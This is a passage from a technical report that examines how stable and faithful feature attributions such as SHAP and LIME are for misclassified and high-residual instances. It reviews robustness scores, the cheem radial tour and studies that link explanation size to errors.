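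They compare two ways of making the copies. The random version adds a little noise to every number and occasionally switches a category, so it can produce off-support inputs. The other version uses real rows as a guide. It first divides a validation set into clusters of about 10 rows and represents each cluster by its most central row, the medoid. To alter an instance, it finds the instance's cluster, picks one of the nearest other medoids at random, and moves each number about 5% of the way towards that medoid. Each category has a 5% chance of taking the medoid's value. If an apartment has 80 square metres and the medoid has 100, the copy has about 81. (These are the default settings, which Vascotto and colleagues adjusted for some datasets.)

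Scores were higher on average with the medoid version, as Vascotto and colleagues expected for copies that resemble real data. But each step grows with the distance to the medoid. An apartment 1 unit from the chosen medoid moves by about 0.05, while an isolated apartment 10 units away moves by about 0.5. A low score for the isolated apartment may reflect this larger step as well as a less stable attribution.

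The last step checks the instance's score against the scores of similar rows. Vascotto and colleagues compute $\hat R$ for every row in the validation set and fit a nearest-neighbour regressor, which predicts a new instance's score from those of the closest rows, seven by default. With their usual threshold of 0.80, there are three possible results:

| Instance's own score | Score predicted from similar rows | Result |
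|---|---|---|
| at least 0.80 | at least 0.80 | robust |
| at least 0.80 | below 0.80 | uncertain |
| below 0.80 | any | non-robust |

An instance that scores 0.85 among rows that average 0.70 is therefore uncertain. Vascotto and colleagues consider such cases the most interesting because the good score might be due to chance in an unstable region, and they advise having a person examine both the prediction and the explanation.

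### Results on eight datasets

No one knows the true stability of an explanation, so Vascotto and colleagues validated their score indirectly. They trained three networks of different sizes but similar accuracy on each dataset and checked whether all three predicted the same class for each instance. They expected more disagreement on instances with low scores.

The table gives their results for the combined explanation with medoid-based copies. The two disagreement columns split the test instances only by each instance's own score, so the first column includes the uncertain instances. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random instance on which the networks agree scores higher than a random instance on which they disagree. It is averaged over the three networks, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

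| Dataset | Robust | Uncertain | Non-robust | Disagreement, score at least 0.80 | Disagreement, score below 0.80 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 62.8% | 9.2% | 28.0% | 17.8% | 43.6% | 0.66 |
| adult | 63.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% | 6.2% | 19.3% | 0.70 |
| bank | 65.2% | 7.1% | 27.7% | 4.0% | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| ocean | 79.1% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 14.8% | 19.7% | 0.52 |
| white wine | 7.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 0.48 |
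| beans | 74.6% | 7.2% | 18.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| cancer | 62.0% | 12.0% | 26.0% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.73 |
| mushroom | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | none |

The score works best on the first three datasets. On heloc, which contains credit applications, the networks disagreed on 43.6% of the low-scoring instances and 17.8% of the others. Even there, 64 of the 125 instances they disagreed on scored at least 0.80. On beans the score made almost no difference, and on white wine and ocean the AUC is close to chance. The cancer result is based on four disagreements among 50 instances.

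The mushroom networks classified every row correctly and their predictions never differed, yet 98.8% of the explanations counted as non-robust. Vascotto and colleagues attribute this to using the same threshold for every dataset, and they chose 0.70 for mushroom. But if the threshold has to change with the dataset, a score of 0.80 could count as robust on one dataset and non-robust on another.

The results also depend on how the analyst combines the three methods. When Vascotto and colleagues averaged the attributions instead of the rankings, the share of robust instances rose from 62% to 100% on the cancer dataset but fell from 79.1% to 53.5% on the ocean dataset. On the bank dataset, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.39. Random copies worked better than medoid-based ones on the adult dataset, raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.83.

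A high AUC would still be indirect evidence. Networks tend to disagree near a decision boundary, so the score may partly measure how close an instance is to the boundary. Networks that predict the same class may also rely on different features, like the two models that each copied a different feature.

### Several kinds of model at once

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network trained on the same data. They devised new attributions for the first two and used DeepLIFT for the network. They also averaged the three attributions, after reversing the signs for any model that predicted the other class.

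The AUC values were again mixed. They ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 on heloc and from 0.71 to 0.92 on cancer, but the models disagreed on only four cancer instances. The network's score had an AUC of 0.39 on bank and 0.05 on white wine. On white wine, its explanations nearly always scored higher where the models disagreed, the reverse of what the method assumes.

The 2025 paper also reports lower average scores for LIME (0.18 to 0.56 across the five datasets) and SHAP (0.09 to 0.36) than for DeepLIFT (0.79 to 0.98) on the same networks. Sampling noise may account for part of the difference, because each copy requires a new run of LIME or SHAP. An analyst can check this by rerunning the method on the unchanged instance. If two such runs have a rank correlation of only 0.5, an average of 0.5 across the neighbourhood is no evidence that the neighbours' attributions differ.

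### What a correlation of 0.80 can hide

Suppose an explanation ranks four features, and in every altered copy the top two change places. Each moves by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8.$$

The explanation meets the threshold exactly, even though the most important feature is different in every copy. With 16 features, as in heloc, the same swap gives $1-12/4080\approx 0.997$. A user who reads only the top features would see the same reversal in both cases.

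Spearman's coefficient gives changes at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as changes at the top. Suppose the top four of 16 features never move, while the other 12 have scores near zero and end up in random order. The average correlation is then about 0.58, and the explanation counts as non-robust even though its four most important features are stable. When users see explanations as short lists, it makes sense to compare the top few features separately, as *Beyond Detection Accuracy* does with the top five.

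The average can also be high when a minority of copies have very different rankings. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. If 90 copies have the original ranking and 10 have it reversed, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the explanation still passes. Vascotto and colleagues state that their score always lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative if enough copies have reversed rankings. The combined ranking uses absolute scores, so it could stay the same even if all three methods changed a feature's sign from positive to negative between the instance and a copy.

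The most serious problem for misclassified instances is that Vascotto and colleagues discard every copy whose predicted class differs from the original's. They do this because they always explain the predicted class, and explanations of two different classes are not comparable. According to Mishra and colleagues, tests that alter the input generally require the prediction to stay the same or similar. But this filter removes evidence of instability for instances close to a class boundary. Suppose 40 of 100 copies cross the boundary and their rankings have a correlation of −0.5 with the original, while the other 60 have the original ranking. All 100 copies would give a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, but the 60 left after filtering give a score of 1.

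Vascotto and colleagues choose their settings so that at least 95% of copies survive on average, but an individual instance can still lose many more. In the 2025 paper, a copy had to keep its class under all three models to survive. For one cancer instance, on which the network disagreed with the other two models, only two of 100 copies survived, so the combined explanation's score came from two comparisons.

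The share of surviving copies is itself informative, so an analyst could report it next to the score. On the bank dataset, it averaged 91% where the three models agreed and between 49% and 70% where one disagreed, although the heloc dataset showed no such pattern. Alternatively, the analyst could keep all the copies and explain the same class for each, which makes the explanations comparable on both sides of the boundary.

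### Explanations that never change

A method that returned the same list of scores for every instance would pass nearly all these tests. Its Lipschitz ratio would be 0, and its reiteration similarity and rank correlation would be 1. It would also score a perfect 1 on the measure in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which is based on how much small random noise changes the attribution.

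Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, tried this with an image classifier. They included Fake-CAM, a sham method that marks everything except the top-left corner as important, whatever the image shows. Its Lipschitz ratio was 0, better than that of any real method they tested.

Conversely, a correct attribution can have a very high ratio. In the function with outputs of 8 and −4, the SHAP score of feature 1 jumps from −3.75 to +3.75 at the boundary. The score should change there because the model's output does. For two instances on opposite sides of the boundary, each 0.01 away from it, the score changes by 7.5 over a distance of 0.02, so the ratio is at least 375. It grows without limit as the instances move closer together.

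Xu-Darme and colleagues compare what the explanations of two nearby inputs imply about the model. They treat each explanation as a set of slopes, use those slopes to draw a straight line from its input, and measure the gap between the two lines at the midpoint between the inputs. They then divide the gap by the distance between the inputs. The instance's score is the largest such ratio in the neighbourhood.

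For the model $f(t)=t^2$, the gradient is 2 at input 1 and 2.4 at input 1.2, so its Lipschitz ratio for this pair is 0.4/0.2 = 2. At the midpoint, 1.1, the line from the first input is at 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 and the line from the second is at 1.44 − 2.4 × 0.1 = 1.2, so the gap between them is zero. A constant explanation with a slope of 0 has a Lipschitz ratio of 0, but its lines are at 1 and 1.44, so its ratio on the new measure is 0.44/0.2 = 2.2.

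On 50 test images with random noise, the new measure was 3.70 for Fake-CAM and practically 0 for plain gradients. A second sham method, which always highlights the centre of the image, was harder to detect because it scored 0.61, only slightly worse than the 0.59 of a real method called FEM. SHAP scores are contributions, so an analyst would have to convert them into slopes before applying the measure.

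### Neighbours with similar outputs

Another response is to change which inputs count as similar. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that two images can look alike to a person while the model treats them very differently. When they added slight random noise to copies of an image, the model misclassified about half of them, and slightly more noise raised this to 85%. If the attributions of such copies differ, the fault may lie with the model.

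Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, compares an image $x$ only with images $\tilde x$ that are close to it and have a similar output for the predicted class $y$:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\qquad \|x-\tilde x\|\le\rho.$$

$F_y$ is the model's raw score for the class, before conversion to a probability. The result is the average distance between the two attributions, so lower is better. Kiourti and colleagues train a separate image generator for every image they test to produce suitable images. Training took about 46 seconds per small photograph and three minutes per chest X-ray.

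Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure on three image datasets, with one well-trained and one badly trained model for each. For chest X-rays, the two models' accuracies were 94.5% and 76.5%. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On one dataset, the older measure placed Integrated Gradients last for the good model and fourth for the bad one. They conclude that their measure evaluates the attribution method and not the model's training. But a consistent ranking can still be wrong. Listing the methods alphabetically, for example, would also give the same order for both models. They also found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method but the least faithful.

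This approach does not solve the problem of the constant explanation, whose attributions are the same for every input. Similar outputs can also have different reasons. In the model where the sign of feature 6 determines which two features count, two inputs with opposite signs for feature 6 can both produce 0.5, but the correct attributions are to different features. Output Similarity-based Robustness would count this difference as instability.

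### Adding features to the explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, hold the attribution fixed and test the prediction instead. They keep the highest-scoring quarter of the features, hide the rest, and check whether the prediction changes when they reveal a few more. In one example, the model recognised a loggerhead turtle from only the patches of a photograph that LIME had selected, but with three more patches it predicted a coral reef.

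An older standard, hard stability, requires the prediction to survive every possible addition of up to $r$ features. Jin and colleagues propose soft stability, which measures the proportion of additions that it survives:

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\big[f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the selected features, $\alpha'$ marks the same features plus up to $r$ others chosen at random, $x\odot\alpha$ is the input with everything else hidden, and $\cong$ means that the predictions match. An analyst can estimate $\tau_r$ for any model by sampling. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

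$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. An error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence takes 150 model runs, however many features there are.

A constant explanation doesn't automatically score well on this measure, because the features it selects have to sustain the prediction. On 2,000 photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random selection. On short texts, the methods were hard to tell apart. In the 2025 comparison by Vascotto and colleagues, however, LIME and SHAP had by far the lowest rank correlations. The two studies use different data and measure different things. A method can choose a set of patches that reliably supports the prediction even if the order of its scores changes from one run to the next.

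Soft stability does not account for the order or signs of the selected features, and hiding three quarters of an image creates an off-support input. The formula compares the model's prediction on the enlarged selection with its prediction on the original selection, not on the full image. A model might classify a photograph as a turtle but the selected patches alone as a coral reef. If it keeps predicting coral reef as patches are added, the stability rate is 1, although the explanation does not support the turtle prediction. An analyst should therefore first check that the selected features alone produce the model's original prediction.

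## What does changing one feature's weight in the explanation reveal?

With the R package cheem, an analyst takes the SHAP scores of a wrongly predicted instance, raises or lowers the weight of one feature, and checks whether the instance still looks like others of its class. Spyrison and colleagues, who devised the method, warn that SHAP scores can mislead and propose using the method to judge how much a score explains.

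The analyst first chooses a primary instance that the model predicted badly and a comparison instance that has similar feature values but a good prediction. To guide this choice, the package draws a two-dimensional summary of the data, a similar summary of every instance's SHAP scores, and a plot of observed against predicted values, with red circles around the misclassified instances.

The software then divides the primary instance's scores by their overall length, so that their squares add up to 1, and uses the results as weights $a_j$. Every instance in the data gets a position $p$ on a line:

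$$a_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k \phi_k^2}},\qquad p=\sum_j a_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in standard deviations from its mean. In the worked example, the scores of +6 and −2 have a length of $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.32$, so the weights are about 0.95 and −0.32. In the linear version of that example, the instance is 2 units above average on feature 1 and 2 units below on feature 2. If a unit is one standard deviation, its position is 0.95 × 2 + (−0.32) × (−2) ≈ 2.53. The scaling discards the size of the scores, so an instance with scores of +0.06 and −0.02 would get the same weights.

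For a classifier, cheem draws a density curve of each class's positions and marks the two chosen instances with vertical lines. For a regression model, it plots the positions against the observed values and the residuals.

The radial tour is an animation that changes one feature's weight in small steps. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, so the other weights grow or shrink in proportion. With weights of 0.6, 0.64 and 0.48, removing the first feature changes the others to 0.8 and 0.6, and raising it to full weight reduces the others to zero. If the classes overlap more when a feature's weight falls, Spyrison and colleagues infer that the feature is important for separating them. In regression, if the primary instance moves a long way, they infer that its prediction is sensitive to the feature.

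### A Gentoo penguin with short flippers

The first example is a random forest that identifies the species of 333 penguins from bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass. It misclassified penguin 243, a Gentoo, as a Chinstrap. The two bill measurements had large SHAP scores for this bird, while flipper length and body mass had small ones. In the projection that uses these scores as weights, the bird looked much more like a Gentoo than a Chinstrap.

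Spyrison and colleagues first varied the weights of the two bill measurements, which revealed nothing unusual about the bird. When they raised the weight of flipper length, the bird looked increasingly like a Chinstrap. They concluded that flipper length was important for the wrong prediction, although its SHAP score was small. A follow-up plot of flipper length against bill length supports this conclusion. The bird has unusually short flippers for a Gentoo, and on these two measurements it is closer to the Chinstraps.

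Some evidence also suggests that the forest relies on flipper length. Cook fits a forest to the same data in the lecture slides *Visually exploring local explanations to understand complex machine learning models* and reports how much its accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled. Shuffling flipper length lowers accuracy for Gentoos by about 34 percentage points, more than shuffling any other measurement.

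The textbook chapter *Diagnostics for classification models* attributes the error more to the forest. It also has a single Gentoo mistaken for a Chinstrap, probably the same bird. In animated projections of all four measurements, this bird moves with the other Gentoos, and a wide gap separates them from the other species. A decision tree splits the data on one measurement at a time, so it makes poor use of how a species' measurements vary together. Linear discriminant analysis, which can draw slanted boundaries, separates the Gentoos cleanly. The two explanations are compatible, since short flippers are more likely to cause an error in a model that checks flipper length on its own.

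### Why the flipper score was small

Cook observes that the other Gentoos had larger scores for flipper length than this bird did, so its small score distinguishes it from them and need not be a fault in the SHAP values.

Spyrison and colleagues don't state which model output the SHAP scores explain. If it was a species number from 1 (Adelie) to 3 (Gentoo), as in Spyrison's tutorial on the same penguin, the average over the 146 Adelies, 68 Chinstraps and 119 Gentoos is 1.92. The scores for a prediction near 2, the number for Chinstrap, then add up to almost nothing, while those for a confident prediction of Gentoo add up to about +1.08. The forest could therefore call penguin 243 a Chinstrap because the usual push towards Gentoo was too weak, without any feature pushing it towards Chinstrap.

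Subtracting the bird's scores from those of a correctly classified Gentoo would show which feature's contribution toward Gentoo was missing. If both sets of scores use the same background data, the differences add up exactly to the gap between the two predictions. The numbers below are invented, except for the average of 1.92.

| | Typical Gentoo | Misclassified Gentoo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
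| Bill length | +0.20 | +0.15 | 0.05 |
| Bill depth | +0.35 | +0.20 | 0.15 |
| Flipper length | +0.40 | +0.02 | 0.38 |
| Body mass | +0.13 | +0.03 | 0.10 |
| Sum of scores | +1.08 | +0.40 | 0.68 |
| Prediction (1.92 plus the sum) | 3.00 | 2.32 | 0.68 |

Flipper length has the smallest score for the misclassified bird but accounts for more than half of the gap. Before the tour begins, the cheem software uses a similar comparison of SHAP scores to suggest which feature to vary. By default, it picks the feature whose scores differ most between the primary and comparison instances. In Spyrison's tutorial, which compares penguin 243 with a correctly classified Gentoo, that feature is flipper length.

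The out-of-bag mismatch may also contribute. The errors in Cook's slides are out-of-bag errors. If the paper's error was also out-of-bag, the full forest may have classified the bird correctly, which would help explain why the bird looked like a Gentoo in the projection.

### Two chocolates, a footballer and a house

The second example is a forest that classifies 88 chocolates as milk or dark from ten nutritional measurements. It misclassified one dark chocolate as milk. Fibre, sugars and calories had the largest SHAP scores, but the chocolate looked dark in the projection, so Spyrison and colleagues inferred that the attribution did not help explain the prediction. They then reduced the weight of sugar to zero, which mainly increased the weight of fibre, and the chocolate moved closer to the milk chocolates. It is a rare dark chocolate with no fibre, and they concluded that this caused the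 misclassification.

The conclusion is plausible, but the sign of the fibre score needs checking. Spyrison and colleagues report a large negative score for fibre and positive scores for sugars and calories. The package manual, *Interactively Explore the Support of Local Explanations with the Radial Tour* (Spyrison, 2022), converts the chocolate types to numbers. R's usual alphabetical order would make dark 1 and milk 2, so a negative score would push the prediction towards dark. The lack of fibre would then have worked against the error. If the scores explain the dark class instead, the negative score fits the paper's account. The paper doesn't state which output it used.

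The forest also misclassified a milk chocolate as dark. Sodium and fibre had scores near zero for this chocolate, but large negative ones for other milk chocolates. At first the chocolate looked equally likely to be milk or dark, and raising the weight of sodium made it look more like milk. Spyrison and colleagues concluded that the model had not accounted enough for sodium. In their discussion, however, they attribute the error to the chocolate's "lowish" sodium value. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if milk chocolates generally contain more sodium, giving sodium more weight should make a low-sodium chocolate look darker. A plot of the sodium values could settle this, but only the penguin example has a follow-up plot.

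In a third example, a forest predicts footballers' wages from nine groups of skills. Lionel Messi's predicted and observed wages are both very high, so the prediction is not an error. As the weight of defensive skills rises, Messi moves away from the far right of the projection. Spyrison and colleagues conclude that his predicted wage would be much lower if defence played a larger role. When they remove either attacking or reaction skills, the other takes its place and his position does not change.

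The last example is a high-residual instance, a house in Ames, Iowa, that sold for far more than the forest predicted. (The paper calls the residual negative, but by this report's definition it is positive.) The comparison house has a similar predicted price, but its prediction was accurate. Lot area has a large SHAP score for the undervalued house and a score near zero for the comparison house. The undervalued house is higher in the projection. As the weight of lot area falls, the undervalued house moves down and the comparison house moves up. Spyrison and colleagues concluded that the forest did not make enough use of lot area.

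But the high SHAP score means that lot area already had a large effect on this prediction. Its influence may still have been too small, or the house may have sold for more because of something missing from the data, such as a new kitchen. The residuals of other houses with large lots would help test the authors' reading. If the forest undervalues most of them too, lot area is a likely cause. *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour*, the version of this work in Spyrison's doctoral thesis, makes a suggestion that would also be easy to test: a boosted model might handle the house better because boosting gives more weight to large errors.

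### A correct attribution with a misleading projection

For regression, Spyrison and colleagues interpret a position in the projection much like a predicted value. A linear model shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the model is $f(z)=z_1+z_2$, with independent, standardised features. For an instance at (−2, 1), the prediction is −1, which is 1 below the average of zero. The SHAP scores are exactly −2 and +1. Scaled to length 1, the weights are −0.89 and 0.45, so the instance's position is

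$$p=\frac{(-2)(-2)+(1)(1)}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 2.24.$$

The model's prediction for the instance is below average, but the instance is far above average in its own projection. The table adds three other instances, projected with the same weights, and shows where they would fall if the weights came from the model's slopes.

| Instance | Prediction | Position using the first instance's SHAP scores | Position using the slopes |
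|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −1 | 2.24 | −0.71 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1.57 | −0.71 |
| (1, 2) | +3 | 0 | 2.12 |
| (2, −1) | +1 | −2.24 | 0.71 |

The slopes put the instances in the right order, while the SHAP scores put the instance with the highest prediction in the middle and another with an above-average prediction at the far left. The SHAP scores already include each feature's distance from its average, and the projection multiplies by that distance again. As a result, when a feature with a positive slope has a below-average value, it lowers the instance's prediction but raises its position.

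With positive slopes, an instance's position in its own projection can therefore never be negative, however low its prediction. This may have influenced the Ames example, where Spyrison and colleagues note that the projection predicts the undervalued house better than the forest does, and see this as evidence that lot area should have had more weight. But an instance's own projection tends to place it high, which automatically looks like an improvement when a house sold for more than the model predicted.

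The same problem can occur with classes. Suppose a classifier computes $2z_1+z_2$ and assigns an instance to class H if the result is positive and to class L otherwise. An instance at (−1, 2.5) gets +0.5, so it belongs to H, and its SHAP scores of −2 and +2.5 are exactly right. Its position in its own projection is 2.58, where about 71% of instances belong to L if the features are independent and normally distributed. An analyst who reasoned as Spyrison and colleagues did about the dark chocolate would conclude that these correct scores don't help explain the prediction.

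A projection that fails to reproduce the prediction therefore does not prove that the SHAP scores are unfaithful. The thesis version warns that the projection does not indicate the model's local shape, although both versions also describe it as a kind of local linear approximation. Ragodos and colleagues propose dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average. This correction would fix the linear example, but it becomes unstable when that distance is close to zero.

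### The model does not run during the tour

Changing a feature's weight changes the direction from which the analyst views the data, but the feature values, the model and its predictions stay the same. Messi's fall in the projection shows that he ranks lower among footballers when defensive skills count for more. Unlike a what-if curve, it does not show a new wage predicted by the forest.

In Spyrison's tutorial, flipper length has the full weight by the eighth frame of the animation. The plot is then just a density curve of flipper length for each species, and the SHAP scores no longer affect it. It correctly shows that penguin 243 has flippers more like a Chinstrap's, but it would look exactly the same if the forest did not use flipper length. Cook's shuffling test supports the authors' reading because it suggests that the forest does use this feature. A more direct test would be to give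 the bird the flipper length of a typical Gentoo and run the forest again. If the prediction changed to Gentoo, the short flippers would be at least part of the reason for the error.

The display can also cause part of the movement between frames. According to the manual, the software by default recentres the positions in each frame and divides them by their standard deviation. If the two features in the linear example had a correlation of 0.9, the positions in the starting projection would have a standard deviation of 0.53, so the instance at 2.24 would appear 4.2 standard deviations from the centre. With all the weight on feature 2, it would appear 1 standard deviation from the centre. Much of this movement comes from the rescaling.

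### Comparing two instances without a projection

An analyst can often get the same clues from the SHAP scores alone. *Diagnostics for classification models* does this for a Gentoo penguin that a neural network misclassified as an Adelie, using separate scores for each class. The last column here is the Adelie score minus the Gentoo score.

| Feature | Score for Adelie (predicted) | Score for Gentoo (true) | Difference |
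|---|---|---|---|
| Bill length | +0.06 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Bill depth | −0.06 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flipper length | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Body mass | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.20 |

Body mass contributed most to the Gentoo being misclassified as an Adelie, while bill depth favoured the correct class. The chapter also compares the bird with the other Gentoos and finds that only its body mass score is unusual. The scores explain a named class, so their signs are clear, unlike those in the chocolates example.

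Another option is to calculate the scores against the comparison instance from the start. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) proposes Pairwise Shapley values, which explain a prediction relative to one similar instance instead of a large background dataset. According to the paper, such explanations are more intuitive for house prices because they resemble the way appraisers value a home. The scores then add up to the difference between the two predictions. The two Ames houses have similar predicted prices, so the total would be close to zero, and negative scores for other features would have to offset a large positive score for lot area. This would show how two different houses came to have similar predictions, but not why one sold for more.

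All these comparisons depend on the choice of the second instance. Spyrison and colleagues recommend one with similar feature values, but they chose the comparison house in Ames for its similar prediction. If that house's lot is much smaller, a large difference in the scores for lot area is expected and has little to do with the error. In the current tutorial, Spyrison compares a house with its nearest neighbour by SHAP scores. This is a poor way to explain an error, because two instances with nearly the same scores also have nearly the same prediction, and subtracting the scores leaves little to examine.

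### Illustrations and a user study

The tour can help an analyst choose which features to examine. It can draw attention to a feature with a small score, as it did with the penguin's flippers, and the analyst can then plot that feature or run the model with a different value. Spyrison and colleagues recommend cross-checking with further plots and say the work is too laborious for more than a few instances.

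Their examples do not show how often the method finds the real cause of an error. To measure that, they would have needed errors with known causes, for instance from simulated data, and a count of how often analysts identified those causes with and without the tour.

A separate chapter of the thesis, *A Study on the Benefit of a User-Controlled Radial Tour*, does measure accuracy, but on a different task. In that study, 108 people recruited online, all with at least an undergraduate degree, completed 648 trials in total. Each trial showed simulated data with four or six features and several coloured clusters. Participants had up to a minute to tick every feature that contributed more than an equal share to separating two of the clusters. They used the radial tour, an animation they could not steer (the grand tour), or static plots from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise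 many features in a few dimensions.

For each ticked feature, the scoring rule squares the difference between that feature's share of the separation and an equal share. It adds the square to the score if the feature's share is above the equal share and subtracts it if the share is below. With four features and all the separation in one of them, ticking only the right feature gives a score of (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.56, and ticking a wrong one lowers the score by about 0.06.

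When a single feature separated the clusters, participants using the radial tour scored 0.14 higher on average than those using static plots, a statistically significant difference. The grand tour's advantage of 0.06 could have been due to chance. The radial tour's estimated advantage was only about 0.02 when two features shared the separation in a ratio of one to two, and about 0.08 when they shared it evenly. Participants also preferred the radial tour.

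These results suggest that steering the projection helps people see which feature separates two visible groups, at least when one feature accounts for most of the separation. The study did not involve a model, SHAP scores or wrong predictions. Participants also saw two-dimensional scatterplots, whereas cheem projects the data onto a single line. An analyst with a misclassified penguin has the harder task of working out which features the model used, and these may differ from the features that separate the species in the data.

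## Are attributions measurably less reliable on misclassified and high-residual instances?

To learn about errors in general, researchers have to explain many right and wrong predictions with the same method and compare the two groups, because one misclassified penguin with a puzzling attribution proves little. Few studies have done this, and most of them use image classifiers.

"Explanations of errors are unreliable" can refer to three different findings: the explanations look different, for instance because they involve more features; they are less stable; or they are less faithful. Only lower faithfulness would mean that they describe the model less accurately. So far, researchers have good evidence that explanations of errors look different and mostly indirect evidence that they are less stable. Direct tests of faithfulness have found no consistent drop.

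### Larger pixel sets for misclassified images

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured how much of an image a classifier needs to give the same answer as it did for the whole image. Their software, ReX, blanks out parts of the image, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and ranks the pixels by their influence on the predicted class. It then adds pixels back to a blank image, most influential first, until the classifier gives its original answer. The restored pixels are called a minimal sufficient pixel set, although ReX only approximates the minimum.

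Kelly and colleagues tested 15 classifiers on 500 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. For all 15, the sets were larger on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Averaged over the classifiers, the sets covered 12.2% of the image for correct predictions and 14.7% for wrong ones. After adjusting for differences between classifiers, they estimated that sets were 2.6% larger for misclassified images, with a standard error of 0.4%. Judging by the averages, this means 2.6 percentage points of the image's area, so the sets were about a fifth larger.

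On a second collection, CalTech-256, the estimate was 3.3%, based on only 50 images. The classifiers' accuracies imply about 37 errors in 750 predictions. The paper gives a standard error of 0.01%, which is implausibly small for so few errors and may have been meant as 1%.

Kelly and colleagues suggest using set size to check new predictions, but they did not measure how many errors this would catch. Each classifier would need its own cutoff. One classifier's sets averaged 5.2% of the image when it was right and 6.5% when it was wrong, while another's averaged 23.1% and 27.1%.

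The sets for wrong predictions are larger, but by ReX's standard they are as faithful as the others, because ReX accepts a set only if it reproduces the predicted class. Some of the errors may also be in the labels. For example, two classifiers called one photograph "television" where the official label was "home theater", and Kelly and colleagues warn that ImageNet's labels are noisy.

### Explanation size as a sign of error

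In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a much bigger difference with a stricter kind of explanation. Their system, VeriX+, looks for a set of pixels for which a verification program can prove that the predicted class will not change if those pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the average set contained 177 of the 784 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong.

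A simple linear classifier shows where such a difference can come from. Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by a score of $m$, and changing one pixel by $\varepsilon$ can shrink this lead by at most $\varepsilon w$. About $m/(\varepsilon w)$ pixels can then vary freely, and the explanation has to contain the rest of the $d$ pixels:

$$\text{size}\approx d-\frac{m}{\varepsilon w}.$$

With $d=784$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $w=1$, a lead of 30 gives a set of about 184 pixels and a lead of 20 gives about 384. The formula does not use the true label. Set size measures how close the instance is to the decision boundary, so wrong predictions get larger sets if their leads tend to be smaller.

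If the lead is large enough, no permitted change can alter the predicted class and the set is empty. This happened for 4% of the digits that the network classified correctly and 0.3% of those it misclassified. For a second network, which Wu and colleagues trained to resist deliberate tampering with its inputs, the figures were 52.3% and 2%.

To test size as a sign of error, they collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions each for the digits and for German traffic signs. Size alone predicted errors about as well as the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability). For each dataset, they then trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the size and confidence of 700 of the 1,000 predictions and tested it on the other 300. It correctly labelled predictions as right or wrong 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

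Wu and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a detector that uses confidence alone, so it is unclear what explanation size adds beyond confidence. Confidence also takes no extra computation, whereas a verified explanation took about 28 seconds per digit and 150 seconds per traffic sign on comparable networks.

The equal numbers of right and wrong predictions also make the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. The digit network is about 94% accurate, so it misclassifies about 62 of every 1,000 digits. If the detector were 82% accurate for right and wrong predictions alike, it would flag 51 of these errors along with 169 correct predictions, so fewer than one in four flagged predictions would be wrong.

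*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) uses attributions to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. It measures how poorly each feature's value can be reconstructed and weights that error by the feature's attribution, so an odd value counts for little if the model hardly used that feature. But the weights help only if the attributions are faithful for patients with odd values, and off-support inputs are a particular concern for these patients.

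### Faithfulness for right and wrong answers

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of faithfulness in *Tracing the Evidence*. They attributed the responses of a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to patches of the image and pieces of the question. In the deletion test, they removed the highest-ranked parts of the input first and measured how quickly the model's original response became less likely. In the insertion test, they restored them in the same order and measured how quickly the response became likely again. A faithful ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

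They tested eight attribution methods on three sets of questions, so each test has 24 comparisons of right and wrong answers. The table shows how often the attributions for wrong answers scored better. It also shows the scores of VTRACE, the method Yuan and colleagues propose, on one set of mathematical questions.

| Test | Parts ranked | Wrong answers scored better | VTRACE, right answers | VTRACE, wrong answers |
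|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | image and text | 22 of 24 | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | image and text | 21 of 24 | 0.174 | 0.194 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | image only | 17 of 24 | 0.663 | 0.655 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | image only | 0 of 24 | 0.297 | 0.373 |

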